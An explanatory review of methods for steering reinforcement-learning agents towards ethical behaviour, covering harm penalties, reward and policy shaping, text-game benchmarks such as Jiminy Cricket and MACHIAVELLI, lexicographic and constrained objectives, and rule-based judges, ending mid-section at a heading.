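# Training-time and test-time methods for making reinforcement-learning agents behave ethically

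## What is being steered, and at what point can it be steered?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The task's designer chooses the reward, which usually measures only progress on the task. An agent trained on such a reward will lie, steal or kill wherever that has brought progress before, because nothing in its training penalizes these acts. Machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, offers two kinds of remedy. Training-time methods change what the agent learns, while test-time methods adjust the trained agent's choices as it acts, without changing the agent itself.

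Researchers often study both in text adventures, games in which the player reads a description of a scene and types what to do next. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 of these games into a test of moral behaviour. In one scene, the player is holding a tiny lizard, and typing "kill lizard" earns three points and produces a graphic description of its death. In another, the player ties a rope to a chest to help a man at the top of a cliff, but earns no points.

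### How an agent comes to prefer the harmful option

The *state* is the situation as the agent receives it, here the text of the scene. An *action* is something the agent can do next; suppose there are only two, killing the lizard and letting it go. The *reward* is the number the game returns, 3 for killing the lizard and 0 for letting it go. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, often a set of probabilities.

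Many agents derive their policy from *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. When γ is near 0, only the immediate reward matters (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*), and when γ is near 1, rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones.

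Q-learning, a standard method, begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the rule, which in slightly different letters is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value among the actions available in that state. The bracket is the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had estimated, and the learning rate η sets what fraction of that gap each update closes. If η is 0.1, all estimates start at zero and nothing of value follows the lizard's death, the first killing raises the estimate for "kill lizard" to 0.3, the second raises it to 0.57, and many repetitions bring it close to 3.

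An action's Q-value also reflects the rewards that later actions can earn. If picking up the lizard earns no reward but leads to the scene where killing it earns 3, then with γ at 0.9 the Q-value of picking it up rises towards 2.7. The harmless act becomes attractive because it makes a harmful one possible, and judging each action separately will miss this.

Many agents choose actions with the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. If killing the lizard has a Q-value of 3 and the only alternative has a Q-value of 0, the agent kills the lizard about 95 times in 100.

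### Four places where a correction can enter

Any correction needs a *judge*, which scores an action as right or wrong. The judge can be a text classifier, a system of rules or stored human labels. Its score can be used to change the reward, the Q-value, the list of allowed actions or the action probabilities.

In *reward shaping*, a designer adds a bonus or penalty to the reward and lets the agent learn as usual. The size of the bonus or penalty matters, because a penalty of 2 still leaves the dead lizard worth a point. *Action Shaping* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 theorem on which shaping terms a designer can remove without changing the optimal policy. These terms are "potential-based", which roughly means that any reward they add when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. An ethical penalty cannot be potential-based, because its purpose is to change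 which policy is optimal.

A correction to the Q-value leaves the reward alone and subtracts a *harm penalty* λ from the estimate whenever the judge's score for an action passes a threshold τ:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if judge(s, a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty at 10, which in practice amounts to a ban. The value of killing the lizard drops from 3 to −7, and its softmax probability falls from 95 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

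A strict filter that removes harmful actions can leave the agent with no available move. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes game scenes in which every option involves a violation, so a designer who uses such a filter has to supply a fallback. A penalty avoids this problem because it ranks the bad options instead of removing them.

The last place is the set of action probabilities. Mujtaba and colleagues take a *base policy*, one trained for task reward alone, and mix its probabilities with those that the judge would assign:

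π(a) = (1 − α) P_base(a) + α P_judge(a)

The *steering strength* α runs from 0, where the base policy alone determines the action, to 1, where the judge does. If the judge gives killing the lizard a probability of 1 per cent and α is 0.5, the agent still kills it 48 times in 100. *Policy Shaping*, an older paper by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, instead multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 17 in 100 for the same inputs. The rule for combining the probabilities can matter as much as the probabilities the judge assigns.

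Most research modifies the reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 and sorted it by the component each paper modifies. They list 22 papers under the reward function, 8 under the policy, 3 under the value function and 1 under the action space. The typical policy paper has the agent learn from an expert's demonstrations, and most of the 8 are not about steering an agent that has already been trained.

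The two families of methods differ in what stays fixed. A training-time method uses the judge's verdicts to adjust the agent's parameters, the numbers that change during learning, so a user who later wants different ethics has to train the agent again. With a test-time method, those parameters stay fixed, and the user can change the judge, its weight and the list of harms between one decision and the next.

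| Place | While the agent is learning | While a fixed policy is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Changes what the agent learns to pursue | No effect, since learning has stopped |
| Q-value | Changes which actions the agent tries, and in some versions the stored estimates | Changes the choice only |
| Allowed actions | The agent never finds out what the struck actions pay | Removes options that the policy may favour |
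| Action probabilities | Changes the experience from which the agent learns | Changes the choice only |

### "Policy shaping" names a place, not a time

*Policy shaping* means changing the agent's choice of action directly, through its Q-values or action probabilities, instead of through the reward. The term covers methods that act at different times. Griffith and colleagues introduced it in 2013 for agents that were still learning. A human observer said "right" or "wrong" after an action, and they treated this feedback as a label on the action itself, whereas earlier methods had converted it into reward. Hendrycks and colleagues used the term for a harm penalty applied to Q-values during training. Mujtaba and colleagues use it for a mixture applied after training.

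Najar and Chetouani describe two methods by Knox and Stone, Q-Augmentation and Action Biasing, that add the same term, a weighted prediction of human approval, to the same Q-value. Q-Augmentation uses the sum to modify the agent's Q-function, whereas Action Biasing uses it only to pick the next action and leaves the Q-function unchanged. Readers therefore cannot tell from the equation alone whether the agent has learned from the correction.

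A penalty can also act during both training and testing. Hendrycks and colleagues measured their agent over the last 50 episodes of training, with the penalty still applied, so their results don't show how the agent would behave without it.

In recent work, Chen and colleagues added a small trainable correction to the actions of agents learning 20 simulated control tasks, then removed it. When the correction was linear, so that the agent's own output layer could reproduce it exactly, the agent absorbed it during training and removing it barely lowered the score. When the correction was a small nonlinear network, removing it lowered the normalised score by between 0.44 and 0.78. A frozen agent absorbed none of the correction. These corrections pursued the same reward as the agent, whereas a moral judge's corrections work against that reward, so the numbers do not carry over. But an agent trained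 with a moral correction may not have learned it, and if the agent's policy is fixed, the correction has to stay switched on.

### Two collections of annotated games

For a long time, researchers had no good way to compare such methods. Vishwanath and colleagues found that very few research teams shared a test setting, and that most compared their ethical agent with one that made no attempt at ethics rather than with a rival method. Two papers in their review used a vegan version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counted as wrong. Larger collections of games with moral labels have since given researchers some shared test settings.

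Jiminy Cricket, built by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a collection of 25 text adventures from the 1980s publisher Infocom. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Players can type any command, so an agent needs a language model to propose plausible ones. Graduate and undergraduate students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally relevant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person has degree 3, theft or injury degree 2, and trespassing or lying degree 1. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower. When two annotators independently labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95 per cent of the time.

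The labels show that the games' points track ordinary morality poorly. Even in walkthroughs written by human experts that reach the full score with few unnecessary misdeeds, 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions were immoral. Penalties were no better calibrated. Players lost ten points for torturing a princess in one scene and the same number for searching a pile of leaves in another.

The second collection is MACHIAVELLI (2023). According to Mujtaba and colleagues, it has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and the agent picks from a list of choices instead of typing. The labels fall into three groups.

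- Violations cover thirteen kinds of act: deception, killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, intending harm, manipulation, broken promises, stealing, trespassing, spying, vandalism, unfairness and a residual "other".
- Power-seeking adds up the agent's gains in physical impact, money, social influence and effect on people's well-being.
- Disutility counts the scenes in which the agent's actions leave other characters worse off.

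To make games of different lengths comparable, Mujtaba and colleagues scale each violation count so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. A *violation score* of 80 means a fifth fewer unethical acts than random play. They report reward as a share of the points available in a game. They used ten of the 30 games set aside for testing, choosing those that best covered ten common types of violation. These types exclude broken promises, vandalism and "other".

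### What the labels measure

An "immoral" label in Jiminy Cricket is a *pro tanto* judgement, meaning that the act is bad in some respect, though other considerations could outweigh it. Killing an attacker therefore gets the label, just as killing a bystander does. MACHIAVELLI's questions to annotators work in much the same way, and its definition of deception includes white lies as well as fraud. Its violation labels carry no degree, so each adds one to the count, but a killing counts twice because the instructions require annotators to mark it as physical harm too. The power labels are even weaker evidence of wrongdoing, since earning an honest wage presumably counts as economic impact.

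Zero violations is also not always achievable. Mujtaba and colleagues note that some scenes require a violation before the player can progress or unlock an achievement. An *oracle*, a judge that reads the benchmark's own labels, is therefore used to show how low the count could go if every action were judged perfectly.

Immorality totals also depend on how far an agent gets. In Jiminy Cricket, the expert walkthroughs accumulate 14.12 points of immorality per episode, against 2.75 for a random agent, but only 0.14 per percentage point of the game completed, against 3.12. A low total may mean that an agent showed restraint or only that it got stuck early. Hendrycks and colleagues ask readers not to treat their labels as absolute moral judgements and strongly discourage using them in deployed systems. Mujtaba and colleagues add that games do not capture the consequences of real decisions.

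### Yardsticks for comparing methods

The games provide two measures. *Ethical behaviour* is measured by the number of harmful acts and, where the labels allow, their severity. *Reward kept* is how much of the base policy's score remains after the correction. The two usually conflict, so a fair comparison looks for the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which neither can improve without the other getting worse.

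Methods require computation at different times. *Retraining compute* is the computation needed to put a new ethical standard into an agent, which can mean a new training run for every game. *Running compute* is the extra computation at each decision, such as passing every available action through a classifier. *Flexibility* is how quickly and finely a user can change which harms count and how much.

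The remaining two concern cases where judging one step at a time is not enough. *Foresight* is whether a correction accounts for an action's later consequences, as with the agent that picks up the lizard for the 2.7 points that its death will bring. *Robustness* is how well the behaviour holds up when the judge errs or when the agent meets scenes unlike those it was trained on.

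## How do harm penalties during training work?

While an agent is learning, a designer can subtract a harm penalty from either its rewards or its Q-values whenever the judge labels an action harmful. The two methods teach the agent different things, and the difference becomes apparent when someone turns the penalty off.

### A penalty on the reward

With reward shaping, the agent learns from r − p instead of r whenever the judge flags its action. In the lizard example, a penalty of 10 changes the reward from 3 to −7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first killing then lowers the estimate for "kill lizard" to −0.7 instead of raising it to 0.3. A softmax agent would still kill the lizard 33% of the time at that point, so it has to kill the lizard several more times before it reliably stops.

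The effect then spreads to earlier decisions. Picking up the lizard was worth 2.7 only because the agent could kill it in the next scene. Once killing has a negative value, the best option in that scene is to let the lizard go, and the value of picking it up falls to 0. The judge never flagged picking up the lizard, yet the agent no longer has a reason to do it. The stored estimates keep these changes, so the designer can switch the judge off after training.

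A penalty of only 0.5 changes little. With it, killing has a value of 2.5, picking up the lizard has a value of 2.25, and the agent still kills 92 times in 100.

### A penalty on the Q-value

The other version keeps the reward unchanged and subtracts a penalty λ from the Q-value of any action whose score from the judge exceeds the threshold τ, giving Q′ = Q − λ. Q is still the agent's estimate, learned from the game's points. The penalty jumps from zero to λ at the threshold. Because λ is in the same units as the reward, its effect depends on how many points the agent's actions can earn.

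If the agent uses Q′ only to choose its next action, it may never learn what killing the lizard is worth. On its first visit both estimates are 0, so with a penalty of 10, killing has a Q′ of −10 and softmax selects it about 5 times in 100,000. The agent almost never kills the lizard, and without an update the stored estimate stays at 0. The agent avoids killing because it hasn't discovered that killing earns a reward, not because it has learned that killing is bad.

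The result is different if the agent has already learned that killing earns points, perhaps because the judge missed an oddly worded command. The stored value of killing is then 3, and the penalty doesn't lower it. The update for picking up the lizard uses the highest stored value in the next scene, so the value of picking it up still climbs towards 2.7. The agent therefore picks up the lizard for points that the penalty then stops it from collecting.

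| Penalty | Value of killing after long training | Value of picking up the lizard | What the agent does once the penalty is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.7 | Picks up the lizard and kills it |
| 0.5 off the reward | 2.5 | 2.25 | The same, slightly less often |
| 10 off the reward | About −7 | 0 | Lets the lizard live |
| 10 off the Q-value when choosing, killing never tried | 0 | 0 | Has no preference until it discovers the 3 points |
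| 10 off the Q-value when choosing, killing already learned | 3 | 2.7 | Picks up the lizard and kills it |

A designer could also use Q′ in the learning update. Using it only in the "max" term would remove the value of picking up the lizard, much as reward shaping does. If Q′ also replaced the old estimate, learning would cancel the penalty. The error that learning reduces would become 3 − (Q − 10), which reaches zero only when Q is 13, so an agent that later lost the penalty would value killing at 13 instead of 3.

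### Which version did the researchers use?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their penalty as a prior on the Q-values that discourages immoral actions, which fits more than one of these versions. Three students at Delft University of Technology later modified the published code, and their accounts differ slightly. Șerbănescu (2023) writes in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression* that learning depends entirely on game progress and that the moral score affects only the choice of action. Timmerman (2023) describes the same order of steps in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do? Optimising a Pluralist Definition of Morality*: a network calculates the Q-values, the program adds the moral score, and softmax picks an action.

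In *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) reports having to edit the network's "forward" method, the function that produces its output, to change the moral score. Training normally calls that function too, so the penalty may have reached the learning update.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the penalty affects only which action the agent chooses. The penalty also stayed on while the researchers measured the results, so the safest assumption is that the 2021 method is a filter that happened to run during training and has to keep running afterwards.

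### The 2021 Jiminy Cricket experiment

The base agent, CALM, uses the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on records of people playing text adventures, to propose commands that suit the scene. A smaller network then estimates a Q-value for each command, and the agent samples one using a softmax over these values. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the language model without the Jiminy Cricket games so that it could not memorise their solutions.

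Their judge was RoBERTa-large, a language model they fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset. They turned each command into a short sentence, such as "I kill lizard.", which the judge scored without a description of the scene. They set the threshold at 0.39, where the judge wrongly flagged one in ten harmless commands. Choosing this threshold required the benchmark's own labels, so the method still partly depended on them.

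Each agent trained for up to 15,000 steps on eight copies of a game at once, with at most 100 actions per episode. Agents tend to get stuck near the start, so the researchers also started them 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the way through an expert's walkthrough of each game. Five starting points in each of 25 games gave 125 experiments per method. The extra starting points more than tripled the number of different labelled events the base agent encountered.

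The main measure, immorality, adds up the degrees of all the harmful acts towards others in an episode. With the penalty of 10, it fell by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, while completion barely changed, from 3.68 to 3.64 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues report the fall in immorality as 64 per cent. They seem to have divided by the smaller number, since 3.13 is about 65 per cent more than 1.90. They appear to make the same mistake elsewhere, describing a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34 per cent when it is 26. They also count 23 games in which immorality fell, but their table shows 22.

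The reduction varied widely between games. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. These two games account for just over half of the total reduction, and in the other 23 immorality fell by about a quarter. Neither agent made any net progress in *Starcross*, so behaving well there did not require giving up points.

Doing less only partly explains why the penalised agent was less immoral. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by checking what would happen if they stopped the base agent earlier in each episode. The penalised agent also behaved better at every stage of training. This is an advantage over reward shaping, because a penalty on the Q-value can prevent an act that the agent has never tried.

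### Why the variants scored differently

Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the experiment with other penalties and other judges, including an oracle.

| Method | Immorality | Completion (%) | Immorality per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (CALM) | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Q-value penalty with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Q-value penalty with soft scores | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
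| Q-value penalty, judge of well-being | 2.44 | 3.96 | 0.62 |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Reward shaping with oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
| Q-value penalty with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |

The largest gap is between the two methods that used an oracle, meaning a perfect judge. Reward shaping left immorality at 1.26, nearly ten times the 0.13 of the Q-value penalty. But the penalties also differed in size, at 0.5 for the reward and 10 for the Q-value, so the gap doesn't establish that the Q-value is the better place for a penalty.

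Softmax makes that difference very large. In these games, immoral acts often go unpunished, and many bring neither reward nor penalty. If such an act has a learned value of −0.5 and the only alternative is worth 0, the agent still chooses it 38% of the time, so even a perfectly learned penalty of 0.5 allows a lot of harm. A fair test of the two places to apply a penalty would have used penalties of similar strength.

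Unlike any ordinary judge, the oracle could also, in effect, look one step ahead. According to Sagar's *Patronus*, it penalised each candidate command by the label of the state the command would lead to, whereas reward shaping applies only after the agent has acted. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.13 to situations that the agent could not avoid.

With the ordinary judge, the gap was much smaller, 2.15 against 1.90. The judge's errors limited both methods, and a stronger penalty does nothing about harm the judge fails to flag. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in reward shaping because the agent experiences an action's consequences before the penalty arrives. They suggest combining the two methods.

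Soft scores, which deducted 10 times the judge's score with no threshold, did worse on both measures. A harmless command with a score of 0.3 would lose 3 points, as much as the lizard is worth, whereas it would lose nothing with the threshold at 0.39. A harmful command with a score of 0.5 would lose 5 points instead of the full 10. The agent therefore gave up useful moves because of low scores and was penalized less for real harm.

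The researchers also tried a judge trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, and flagged actions that scored below a threshold. Total immorality was higher than with the ordinary judge, but the worst acts (degree 3) were rarer, at 0.040 per episode against 0.054. Which judge is better depends on how much worse a murder is than a theft, and the benchmark's scale of 1 to 3 is a somewhat arbitrary measure of that.

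### Did ethical behaviour really cost no reward?

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that their method steers agents towards moral behaviour without sacrificing performance. But there was very little performance to lose, since all the learning agents finished less than 4 per cent of the games on average. They collected only the easiest points, so we can learn little from their results about what the remaining 96 per cent would require.

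The expert walkthroughs suggest that earning the remaining points would require a good deal of harm. They averaged 14.12 on immorality overall, and those that began at the start of a game rather than partway through averaged 22.76. Since the experts avoided most unnecessary misdeeds, an agent with a strict ban on harm would probably have to forgo many points. The number depends on the game. The walkthrough of the detective story *Deadline* scored 0 on immorality, while that of *Zork II* scored 37.6.

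Although the averages are equal, completion changed a lot in some games. It rose in 13 games, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. In *Enchanter* it doubled from 1.79 to 3.57 per cent, and in *Ballyhoo* it fell from 2.47 to 1.01 per cent. There is no obvious reason why a moral penalty would double an agent's score, so much of this variation is probably chance.

A later rerun by Sagar supports that suspicion. It trained the agents again on five of the games, for 10,000 steps. The base agent completed 6.55 per cent and the penalised agent 5.00, a loss of almost a quarter. In the 2021 results for the same five games, the penalised agent had completed more, averaging 6.86 per cent against 6.24. The penalised agent also showed no moral benefit in the rerun, committing 0.10 vices per percentage point completed, against 0.09 for the base agent. Sagar counted vices with new labels from a language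 model, so the moral figures are not directly comparable with the older ones, but the completion figures are.

Sagar's own version did better, completing 6.29 per cent with 0.03 vices per point. It sorted good and bad acts into five moral categories (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and let the user weight each one. It took its penalties from the same labels that Sagar used for scoring, so it is closer to the oracle than to an ordinary judge. It also rewarded good acts as well as penalising bad ones. In *Enchanter*, the language model had labelled the game's warnings about dangerous places as acts of care, so agents earned moral credit for walking towards danger. Without that game, the apparent gain in virtue almost disappeared.

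The Delft students' experiments give a rough idea of how strong a penalty has to be, though all three used a single game, *Suspect*, with few runs, so the details may not hold elsewhere. Timmerman let the moral score change a Q-value by at most 1, and under softmax the agents with this correction behaved more immorally per point of progress than the agent without it. Șerbănescu searched for the weight that best balanced morality and progress, and settled on 4. Lubbers tried a weight of 100,000, and most of these agents got stuck repeating the same kind of act. Only the one that favoured good acts but still counted progress advanced in the game at all. With a weight of 10, agents reached at most 3 per cent of the game, compared with 7 per cent for an agent with no moral term.

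Other researchers have tried to have the agent learn the moral part itself. *Stay Moral and Explore* proposes MorAL, a framework in which the agent imitates its own past play under an objective that includes morality. This produces a moral policy, which the agent combines with its task policy to choose actions. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, the agent learns a person's values from their occasional feedback. Both address a weakness of the 2021 method, which used a ready-made judge and may have taught the agent nothing about morality.

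### The artificial conscience used on MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI paper applied the Q-value penalty to an agent trained on its own benchmark. Mujtaba and colleagues retrained this agent, which they call RL-AC (AC stands for "artificial conscience"), to compare it with their test-time method.

The games offer a list of choices, so RL-AC needs no language model to propose commands. A network scores each choice with a Q-value. The conscience, based on the language model DeBERTa, predicts three things about each choice: whether it is immoral, whether it lowers other characters' well-being, and whether it seeks power. Each prediction has its own threshold and penalty, so one choice can incur several penalties. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps.

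RL-AC's settings differ a good deal from those of 2021, so it only discourages harm that the older agent practically banned. The three penalties are 1, 1 and 2, so even a choice that triggers all of them loses only 4. If that choice was worth 3 before the penalties and the alternative is worth 0, softmax still selects it 27% of the time.

The thresholds, however, are very low, at −3, −3 and −8. Probabilities cannot be negative, so these must apply to the classifier's raw scores. If those scores are log-odds, as is usual, −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5 per cent and −8 to about 0.03 per cent. The conscience would then penalise a choice even if the classifier gave it only a small chance of being harmful. But if it penalises every choice in a scene equally, the penalty does not affect which one the agent picks.

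Mujtaba and colleagues write that the penalty biases the Q-values during training. It is unclear from their description whether the penalty also enters the learning update, or whether it was still active when they tested the agent. As with the 2021 agent, we therefore don't know how much of RL-AC's behaviour is learned and how much comes from the penalty still being applied.

### When the ethics are in the reward

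A recent driving study put the moral judgement entirely into the reward, so it certainly reached the learning update. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a collision and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. Each scenario is described by a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each path. The agent makes one decision per scenario, so later consequences play no part. The researchers trained it on 160 scenarios and kept 40 for testing.

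In the main condition the reward was a weighted sum:

R = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned

R_base covers basic safety constraints, and R_learned comes from a model of human preferences. Two college students with no training in ethics picked the more ethically appropriate decision from each pair they were shown, and the model learned to give that decision a higher score. The larger the difference between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring decision.

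The researchers then measured how often the agent chose the utilitarian answer, the one with the fewest casualties. After two million steps, the agent trained on human preferences chose it in only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. It never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of the full set, so a program that always swerved left would have been correct more often. When the researchers trained the agent directly on a reward from the environment instead of human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

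Mbrice and colleagues also ran a "Kantian" condition, in which the right answer was always to keep course. The agent learned this, but a program that ignored the scene would have scored just as well, so they treat this condition only as a check that their training worked. The utilitarian condition with human feedback was the one that failed.

The researchers argue that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to actively redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this preference accurately. That is plausible, since nobody had asked the raters to minimise casualties. But it doesn't obviously explain why the agent swerved right and never left, unless the scenarios tended to put the self-sacrificing option on one side. The researchers also found that the learned reward levelled off while the true utility of the agent's decisions kept falling, which suggests that the preference model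 had fitted quirks in a small set of comparisons. The study had only two raters, so it can't show whether their bias is common among people or particular to them.

Under either explanation, the training algorithm worked but the reward was flawed. The agent's policy learned whatever the preference model had learned, and correcting the policy would require new comparisons and another training run.

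## How can explicit rules and several objectives be trained into an agent?

A designer who uses a single harm penalty must decide which acts to punish and how heavily. Neufeld (2022) notes in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that researchers had said little about how to make either decision in general. Written rules help in deciding which acts to punish, because a rule can include exceptions and deadlines. Learning ethics separately from the task helps in deciding how heavily to punish them.

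### Two values for every action

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at each step and learns a separate Q-value for each. With two rewards, for example, Q_task might estimate future points and Q_ethics future penalties. If each violation gives a reward of -1, Q_ethics is minus the expected number of future violations, with later ones counting for less. The agent learns both with the ordinary update rule, but it needs a way to combine them when choosing an action.

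Suppose the lizard scene offers four actions, with these learned values:

| Action | Q_task | Q_ethics | Weighted sum, w = 2 | Weighted sum, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the lizard | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss it aside, which may injure it | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Put it down and walk on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *weighted sum* gives each action the score Q_task + w × Q_ethics, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The agent kills the lizard when w is below 2.5 and puts it down when w is above 2.5. No value of w makes it toss the lizard aside, although that action is on the Pareto front, meaning that every alternative earns fewer points or does more harm. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, list this as a general drawback of weighted sums, which can reach only some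 of the policies on the front. They add that weights are hard to choose when the objectives have no common unit.

The *thresholded lexicographic rule* puts ethics first. It caps every Q_ethics at a threshold C and keeps the actions with the highest capped value. Among those, the agent takes the one with the highest Q_task. With C at 0, putting the lizard down ties with standing still, and the agent puts it down because that earns more. With C at −0.5, every action except killing has a capped value of −0.5, so the agent tosses the lizard aside. The rule excludes killing however much it earns. If killing earned 3,000 points, the weighted sum would need a w above 2,999.5 to exclude it.

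Under this rule, Q-learning's usual guarantee no longer applies. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the equation behind its update does not hold for thresholded objectives. One difficulty is that harm the agent did earlier may affect whether it can still meet its threshold, but the current state doesn't record that harm.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a tolerance instead of a fixed threshold. Their agent keeps every action whose value is within τ of the best available action's, which still works in situations where every option does some harm. They proved that the method converges to the right policy, but only if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, which a designer usually can't know in advance. For a larger τ, they showed that the loss on the top objective is eventually at most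 τ/(1 − γ). With τ at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, that allows up to five extra violations, because the agent can use the tolerance again at every decision. The proofs apply to the final policy and don't limit the harm the agent does while learning.

### A budget for violations

Constrained learning replaces the priority order with a budget. The designer sets a limit d on the expected cost, here the number of violations, and the agent maximises reward within it. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the usual method turns this into a single problem:

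max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ]

J(π) is the policy's expected reward and J_C(π) is its expected cost. The multiplier λ serves the same purpose as w, but the training algorithm adjusts it, raising λ when the agent exceeds the budget and lowering λ when the agent stays within the budget. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a vehicle's power consumption with such a multiplier instead of a penalty weight set by hand.

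Suppose the budget is 0.1 violations per episode, and after each episode the algorithm adds 0.1 × (violations − 0.1) to λ. While the agent kills the lizard, λ rises by 0.09 per episode. Once λ passes 2.5, the agent sets the lizard down instead, and λ falls by 0.01 per episode until it drops below 2.5 and the agent kills again. Over a long run the agent kills in about one episode in ten, which matches the budget. But if the designer stops training while λ is below 2.5, the finished agent kills the lizard every time.

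Real training runs can go wrong in a similar way. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a multiplier on simulated control tasks with a budget of 1 per cent. In the pendulum task, the best saved agent violated the safety condition 8 per cent of the time. The final agents averaged 43 per cent, but results varied greatly between training runs. In the quadrotor task, the figure rose from 35 to 59 per cent. A moral budget would rely on the same mechanism, although these tasks did not involve ethics.

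A budget also requires the designer to say how many violations are acceptable. Priority ordering doesn't require the designer to know in advance how safe an agent can be in a given environment, which Skalse and colleagues see as an advantage.

### A theorem prover as judge

Neufeld's *norm-guided reinforcement learning* uses a theorem prover to determine when to punish the agent. The designer writes rules for what the agent must or must not do, and definitions that connect abstract terms to concrete events. At each step, a program translates the scene into logical facts and passes them to the prover with the rules. If the prover can show that the agent's action is forbidden, the ethical reward is −1. Otherwise, it is 0.

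Neufeld illustrates the benefit with traffic law. One rule forbids driving on at a red light, another permits turning right if it is safe, and a definition counts turning right as driving on. The prover uses a "defeasible" logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception overrides it, so it would not penalise a safe right turn, whereas a simple penalty for moving at a red light would apply to safe right turns too.

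Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, because doubling the penalty doubles every Q_ethics and leaves their order unchanged. The designer can therefore use a penalty of any size with the lexicographic rule if the threshold is 0. The size still matters for the weighted sum, because doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling w, and the designer still has to choose w.

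### The vegan Pac-Man test

In the game Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and each ghost eaten is worth 200 points. The "vegan" version of the task forbids eating ghosts, so the rule conflicts with the goal of maximizing the score.

Neufeld first used a maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. A second experiment used a larger maze with two ghosts, and the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the scene instead of storing them in a table.

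| Maze and agent | Games won (%) | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, task reward only | 68.5 | 442 | 0.851 |
| Tiny, weighted sum or lexicographic rule | 82.0 | 434 | 0.142 |
| Larger, task reward only | 90.8 | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Larger, weighted sum | 91.9 | 1,228 | 0.034 |

In the tiny maze, the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule led to the same policy, which lowered the score by only 8 points per game. The agent gave up about 140 points by leaving ghosts uneaten, but it also won more often, and a win scores 1,000 points more than a loss. In the larger maze, the win rate barely changed, and the score fell by roughly the value of the uneaten ghosts.

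The agent in the tiny maze still ate a ghost about once every seven games. Adding the prover as a run-time filter prevented nearly all of these violations. Longer training may also help. In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) combined the theorem prover with Skalse and colleagues' tolerance method and trained agents for 19,000 games in the same maze. A table-based agent ate 0.037 ghosts per game and a neural-network agent ate 0.001, and both won about 95 per cent of their games. Schiehl's agents did worse in the larger maze.

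Neufeld then changed the rules to permit eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. In the larger maze, the agent kept avoiding both. It could not learn the exception because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

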